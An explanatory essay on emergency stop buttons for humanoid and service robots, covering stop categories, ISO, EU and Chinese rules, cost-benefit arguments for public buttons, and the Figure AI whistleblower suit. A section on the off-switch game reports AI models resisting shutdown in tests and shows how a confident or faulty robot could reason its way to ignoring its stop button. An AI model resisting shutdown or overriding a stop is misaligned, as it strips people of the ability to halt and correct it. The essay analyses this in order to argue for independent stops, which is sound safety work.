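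Kneeling is a protective response, not an emergency stop. A separate safety controller triggers it if someone gets too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, wants to go beyond robots that shut off abruptly and need restarting. Graded responses should prevent many needless shutdowns, but a button is still needed because the sensors may miss someone, or the robot may be doing something dangerous unrelated to how close people are. Agility expects to give its first customers access in the first half of 2027, so there is no public record yet of how well the system works.

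Another option is to use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a heavy wheeled base, and its co-founder told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". A wheeled base makes a category 0 stop much safer, although the arms could still drop. Most wheeled robots can't climb stairs, so buyers have to decide whether legs are worth a more complicated stop, and in a restaurant with a flat floor they probably aren't.

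### What the rules require, and where they apply

Standards such as ISO 10218 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows a "harmonised" standard can presume its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer can also prove compliance in another way, but that usually takes more work. The table shows where the main rules apply.

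| Rule | What it covers | Homes and public places? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 | Emergency stops and electrical equipment on machines in general | Not limited to workplaces, but mostly used for industrial machines |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | No |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; a revision extends it to service robots | Yes, but its authors didn't have walking humanoids in mind |
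| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Actively balanced industrial robots | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Some, but it no longer applies directly to machinery |
| China's HEIS 2026 | Humanoid robots | Yes |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gained legal weight in Europe on 7 September 2026, when the EU listed it as a harmonised standard, according to IBF Solutions. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says that the revision took nearly eight years and made requirements for safety functions more explicit. But the standard grew out of work on robot arms in guarded cells, and Robot Today notes that it doesn't address the danger of a robot collapsing when it loses power.

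ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill that gap. It is still a committee draft, which TecnoAndroid says will go to a vote of 89 member countries after the committee has reviewed it. Mint reports that ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. This is consistent with the view of Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE humanoid study group and in September 2025 expected standards for humanoids to take another 18 to 36 months (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). The group had also called for measurable stability tests and rules on how a robot should respond when it starts to fall.

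Even after publication, ISO 25785-1 won't cover the robots that have alarmed the public. It applies only in industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited, so it won't cover a humanoid dancing in a restaurant or one in a home. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, so it wouldn't cover a remotely driven humanoid even in a factory.

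For those places, the closest international standard is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as machines that help people move around, and ISO has been revising it to cover a broader range of service robots. Robot Today points out that it was not written for robots that walk on two legs or use AI to make decisions, so manufacturers have to work out how to apply it to a humanoid. In April 2026, ISO was studying a working draft of ISO 25874, which would set common requirements for service and industrial robots. That draft excludes robots already covered by ISO 13482 or ISO 10218, so it is unlikely to settle how a humanoid in a living room should stop.

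European law applies more broadly than these standards. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, though some notices still give the uncorrected date of 14 January. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the two do not overlap, so machines that reach the market on or before 19 January follow the old Directive. The Regulation covers machines for personal as well as professional use, according to the Cypriot labour inspectorate in Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, so a home humanoid sold in the EU would have to comply.

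The Directive requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and the Regulation keeps this requirement. It suits balancing robots because it rules out a stop that protects one person by dropping the robot on another. Machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk are exempt. A manufacturer might try to claim this exemption for a humanoid that falls when it loses power, but Digit's controlled stop suggests that a less dangerous design is possible.

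The Regulation could also help investigators. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* reports that new machines will have to identify the software they need to operate safely and record evidence of any intervention in it, even an authorised one. If a company changed a robot's safety software after an accident, there should be a record of the change.

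Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let their overseers interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For a standing humanoid, a safe state probably means crouching or sitting before the power goes off. The clause covers only those overseers, so it doesn't give a customer or passer-by the right to a button.

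In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and changed how they apply to robots. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as some used in education or hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Most of the AI Act, including Article 14, no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

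EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission could repeat the wording on a safe halt or explain what it means for a robot that falls over when it loses power. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's general emergency stop requirement will still apply to robots.

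China has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for humanoids. Its industry ministry released a six-part framework called HEIS 2026 on 28 February 2026. Robot Today says the parts include the stability of complete robots, safety and ethics, and uses such as eldercare and household service. The framework calls for robots in public or shared spaces to give priority to humans. It also grades a robot's intelligence on five levels, but a higher grade wouldn't show that the robot stops well. Robot Today's account mentions no specific requirement for an emergency stop, so the framework could cover a Chinese household robot without settling where its stop button should be or whether pressing it makes the robot fall.

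## Should every robot near people have a stop that anyone can use?

The rules that require robots to have an emergency stop mostly leave open who should be able to reach it. A restaurant could put a button on every table or keep the only control in a manager's pocket. The argument for a stop that anyone can use has four premises:

1. People judge danger imperfectly, especially around a machine they don't know.
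2. They may have only seconds to act.
3. A needless stop usually costs little.
4. An injury costs a lot and may be permanent.

If these are all true, nobody should have to feel certain before pressing stop, or look for someone who is allowed to press it. But people who judge danger imperfectly will also stop harmless robots, so the argument depends heavily on limiting the harm from needless stops.

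### How sure should someone be before pressing?

Helander and colleagues' point that the best threshold for pressing depends on how bad each mistake would be can be turned into a formula. Let p be the probability that a robot will hurt someone if nobody stops it. C is the cost of a needless stop, and L is the loss from a missed one, meaning how much worse it is than stopping the robot in time. A person who presses has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, because the stop might be needless. A person who doesn't press has an expected loss of pL. Pressing is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

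p > C/(C + L)

| Situation | C | L | Press if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a dancing robot | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Stopping a heavy robot that may fall | 25 | 99 | About 20% |
| Pausing a robot that could disable someone for life | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Pausing a light toy robot | 1 | 1 | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody who is frightened will work out a probability. But they show why "if in doubt, press" is good advice when stopping the robot does no harm, and worse advice when it might drop a heavy machine on somebody. They also show why some robots, such as toys that can't hurt anyone, hardly need an emergency stop.

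The 20% threshold counts the robot's fall as a loss only when the stop was needless. If the robot falls every time someone stops it, even a justified stop causes a loss of 25, which reduces L from 99 to 74 and raises the threshold to about 25%. An unreliable stop also raises the threshold, but the threshold can stay low. If pausing the dancing robot prevented only half of the injuries, a person should still press stop when the chance of harm was above about 2%.

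C and L should include everyone's losses, but a customer may think mostly about their own embarrassment. The restaurant can reduce that embarrassment with a sign saying that anyone may press the button if they feel unsafe.

### When would a robot leave its stop working?

A robot that chooses its own actions might be able to ignore or disable its stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple mathematical model to work out when such a robot would have a reason to leave the stop alone. They were responding to the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as one of them put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

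In their model, the robot's only goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person can let it act or switch it off. Any outcome with the robot off counts as zero.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.3 probability of being worth −20. If it acts without asking, the expected value is

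0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

A faultless human would allow the action when it was good and switch the robot off when it was bad. The expected value of waiting would then be

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

So the robot does better by leaving the person in control, even though it thinks its plan is probably a good one. It doesn't need a separate rule telling it to obey, because the person pressing the button is evidence that the action would have been bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

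Real people make mistakes. Let f be the false-stop rate, the proportion of good actions that the person blocks, and let m be the missed-stop rate, the proportion of bad actions that the person lets through. Waiting is then worth

7(1 − f) − 6m

| Person at the button | f | m | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 0% | 0% | 7 |
| Makes a few mistakes | 10% | 10% | 5.7 |
| Panics | 50% | 5% | 3.2 |
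| Hesitates | 5% | 50% | 3.65 |
| Presses at random | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Presses almost every time | 90% | 0% | 0.7 |

Panic and hesitation both reduce the value of waiting, but panic can reduce it further. If someone hesitates so much that they never press the button, the value is 1, the same as if the robot had never asked. If someone panics and stops every bad action but also more than six out of seven good ones, the value falls below 1, and the robot would serve them better by ignoring the button.

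Few adults are likely to be that bad at judging a robot, but a small child might be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". They add that this reasoning wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's difficulty is in understanding what is wrong. A button that is too high or too stiff therefore excludes people whose judgement may be good.

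The toddler example is convincing partly because stopping a car in traffic is dangerous. If a toddler paused a robot that was folding laundry, the laundry would just be finished later. A child's poor judgement is a good reason to make stopping safe, but not always a reason to keep the child away from the button.

### What the model leaves out

To represent human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability that a person allows an action worth U is

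1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone they are. With β = 10, a person would block the +10 action 27% of the time but let the −20 action through only 12% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 4.4. That seems plausible for someone deciding calmly. In an emergency, when the stakes are highest, fear and lack of time may make mistakes more common. The model may therefore be too optimistic about people in exactly the situations that an emergency stop is for.

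The model also assumes that the robot can announce its plan and wait for an answer without penalty. A humanoid can't do that before every step, and someone who presses stop is usually interrupting a movement that has already begun. The model also gives "off" a value of zero, which ignores the chance that the robot falls when it is switched off. If "off" had a value of −5 instead, a faultless human would still block the bad action, but the value of waiting would drop from 7 to 5.5.

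People may also lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant program that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which one its code was written for. Code for the new system would crash a computer running the old one, while code for the old system would do little harm on the new one.

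If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code immediately and waits only when it has new-system code. So even a perfectly rational person can get a better result from a machine that sometimes acts without waiting for them. Giving the person more information doesn't always solve this, because Garber and colleagues also found cases where doing so made it optimal for the machine to wait less often.

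A robot could similarly know something that the person at a stop button doesn't. It might be stepping back to avoid a child whom the person can't see. But this is a weak reason to let the robot override the button, because the fault may be in the robot's information.

Suppose a faulty sensor makes the robot certain that its action is worth +10 when it is about to hit someone. If it expects people to block good actions 10% of the time, it will calculate that waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. The same fault that makes the button necessary therefore makes ignoring the button look better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain what a person wants has a reason to wait only if that person never makes mistakes. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too unsure will ask so often that it becomes inefficient.

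Getting a robot's software to accept being stopped is therefore useful, but people shouldn't have to rely on it. According to research cited in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), some AI models have occasionally acted against their own shutdown in simple tests. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is something like self-preservation or just a strong tendency to finish their assigned task, but in either case a robot's emergency stop should not depend on the software that controls the robot.

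### Pranks and nuisance stops

If anyone can stop a robot, some people will do it for fun. Washington's transit authority had the same worry about the stop buttons on its escalators. A low threshold for pressing doesn't answer this objection, because pranksters aren't trying to judge the danger.

Whether pranks outweigh the benefit depends on how common they are. Suppose that a robot is dangerous in one of its 10,000 encounters with people, and that a public button would prevent the injury 80% of the time. With L = 99, the button prevents an average loss of about 79 over those encounters. The table compares this with the loss from needless stops.

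| Needless stops | Total cost if each costs 1 | Total cost if each costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 10 | 250 |
| 1 in 100 encounters | 100 | 2,500 |

These numbers are also invented, and a serious injury is probably far more than 99 times as bad as an interrupted dance. With L = 9,999, the button would save about 8,000, which is more than any cost in the table. But for less serious injuries, a public button is worth having only if needless stops are rare or do very little harm.

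Owners can reduce both the number of needless stops and the time lost to them. A short tone when someone presses the button would draw attention to a prankster, and a lift-up cover would prevent accidental presses. But a loud alarm could put off a shy customer who really is worried, and a stiff cover takes time to open. It would be better to make restarting quick. If a member of staff needs 20 seconds to look around and restart the robot, ten pranks a day would stop it for a little over three minutes in total.

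Some nuisance stops also provide useful information. If ten customers a day stop the same robot, it may be coming too close to them. An owner who disconnects the button to end the interruptions loses this information as well as the protection, so the robot shouldn't be able to run while its button is disconnected.

### When stopping could hurt someone

A visitor might see a care robot lifting a frail man from his bed to a wheelchair, think he looks uncomfortable, and press stop. If the robot's arms go limp, the man will fall to the floor, and the needless stop will have caused the kind of injury the button was supposed to prevent.

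The button should make this robot stop moving without letting go of the man. Brakes that lock when the power goes off can hold him where he is. He can't stay there for long, so a helper needs a way to lower him by hand. The robot should also call for help, because he may be alone. The man should be able to reach a stop himself, since he will usually be the first to know that a strap is hurting him.

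*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a paper on the theory of switching off AI systems, notes that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. That is true of the care robot, but manufacturers could easily use it to excuse a robot that keeps going. They can avoid this by deciding in advance how the robot will stop while it is carrying someone, and testing it with a dummy. The exception then changes what the robot does after someone presses the stop, and the robot never decides whether to stop.

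A similar objection is that a two-legged robot may fall when someone stops it, which is why C could be 25 instead of 1. But keeping the button away from the public doesn't remove this danger, because the robot can also fall if it trips or has a motor fault. A robot that is too dangerous for a customer to stop is probably too dangerous to have beside the customer's table. The owner should keep people out of the area where it could land, or use a robot on wheels.

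### Hijacked remote stops

If a stop works over the internet, someone far from the robot could misuse it. An attacker might halt every delivery robot in a hospital at once, or repeatedly stop one that is carrying urgent medicine.

This is a reason to limit remote stops, but a stop that anyone can use doesn't have to work remotely. A prankster has to be next to the robot to press a button wired into it. Staff who need a wireless stop can carry one paired with a particular robot in advance, so the robot can reject messages from unpaired devices without anyone logging in during an emergency.

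Pairing a robot with its remote can't prevent every attack. A robot should halt when it loses its remote's signal, so someone can halt it by jamming that signal. If the robot stops safely, this is just a nuisance in most places, but a hospital would also need another way to deliver medicine.

A forged message that restarts a stopped robot would be more dangerous, because someone might be freeing a trapped hand. A radio command should therefore never override a pressed stop button. Only a person standing next to the robot, who can see whether anyone is in its way, should be able to release the button.

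### False reassurance

A visible stop button could make a robot seem safer than it is. Parents might let their children go closer, and owners might decide they no longer need a barrier. That would be a mistake with a humanoid that can kick, since a kick is over before anyone can press the button.

This effect could cancel out the benefit of the button. Suppose that robots would injure 100 people a year without public buttons, and that the buttons prevent 30% of injuries. If people behave as before, 70 are injured. If they become so much more relaxed that dangerous encounters increase by half, 105 are injured, five more than without the buttons. In this example, the buttons stop reducing injuries once dangerous encounters increase by more than about 43%. A button alone seems unlikely to cause an increase that large, but it could happen if owners also removed the barriers.

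Owners should therefore choose the robot's speed and its distance from people as if nobody will press the button in time. They can also use the sign beside the button to warn people to keep back, so that people don't see the stop as permission to come closer. Staff should test the button regularly, because people who trust a broken button will waste seconds pressing it when they could be moving away.

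### A pause for everyone or a power cut for staff

One compromise is to give everyone a gentle stop and keep the harsher one for people who know the robot.

| | Pause for everyone | Power cut for trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot does | Halts and keeps its balance | Loses power and may fall |
| Cost of a needless stop | A short interruption | A restart, and perhaps damage or an injury |
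| Illustrative threshold | 1% | About 20% |
| Main weakness | It needs working motors and controls | The trained person may be too far away |

This suits what each group knows. A customer who can't tell a bold dance move from a malfunction gets the stop that does little harm if they are wrong. A trained operator can check whether anyone is standing where the robot would fall before cutting its power.

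But a pause that relies on the robot's ordinary software can fail when people most need it, leaving the customer with no other way to stop the robot. A pause that leaves the motors powered also can't replace an emergency stop, because it is only a category 2 stop.

Combining the two kinds of stop in one public button would be safer. Pressing it would start a category 1 stop, and an independent timer would cut the power if the robot kept moving. The person pressing it wouldn't have to know which kind of stop the situation needed.

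If a robot keeps moving after someone tries to pause it, cutting its power makes sense because the robot is much more likely to be dangerous. Suppose that 2% of the robots people try to pause are dangerous. The pause fails on half of the dangerous ones, because the fault that makes them dangerous also disables the pause, but on only one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. In 10,000 attempts, the pause would fail on about 100 dangerous robots and ten harmless ones. About 91% of the robots that kept moving would therefore be dangerous, far above the 20% threshold for risking a fall.

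Staff would still need a way to cut the power immediately in some situations, such as when a robot is thrashing on the floor. Only staff should restart the robot, after checking why someone stopped it. In a restaurant, the public button could be on a nearby wall as well as on the robot, so that people don't have to approach one that frightens them.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Manufacturers decide what kind of stop a robot has, and one is in a dispute over how seriously it took that decision. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. The company denies his allegations.

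According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel says in the complaint that a Figure robot produced forces twenty times the threshold of pain in impact tests in July 2025, and by his calculation more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee, and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

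Gruendel then allegedly tried to get an emergency stop added for the robots that employees worked beside. The company seemed to support this at first but more or less abandoned it, according to Gizmodo's summary of the complaint. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, says he had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and had warned managers about the end of safety certification work. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a post on an independent blog, makes the most specific claim, that Figure cancelled the certification of the emergency stop itself. Kalil also reports an allegation that the company removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

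If Figure did cancel the certification, employees and customers would have less evidence that the robots' stop button would work when they needed it. The button could still work without being certified.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says in his complaint that he had received a $10,000 raise and praise for his work about a month before he lost his job on 2 September, and that Figure told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction.

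News reports cover the complaint and the company's denial, but there seems to be no public report of a ruling or settlement in the case.

A verdict might not settle whether the robots were safe. DDG explains that one of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Another treats a dismissal within 90 days of a safety complaint as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Gruendel could therefore win even if the robots were safe. Figure could win by proving that he performed badly, even if the robots' emergency stop was inadequate. Someone considering buying a humanoid would learn more from published tests of how long it takes to stop and how often it falls when stopping.
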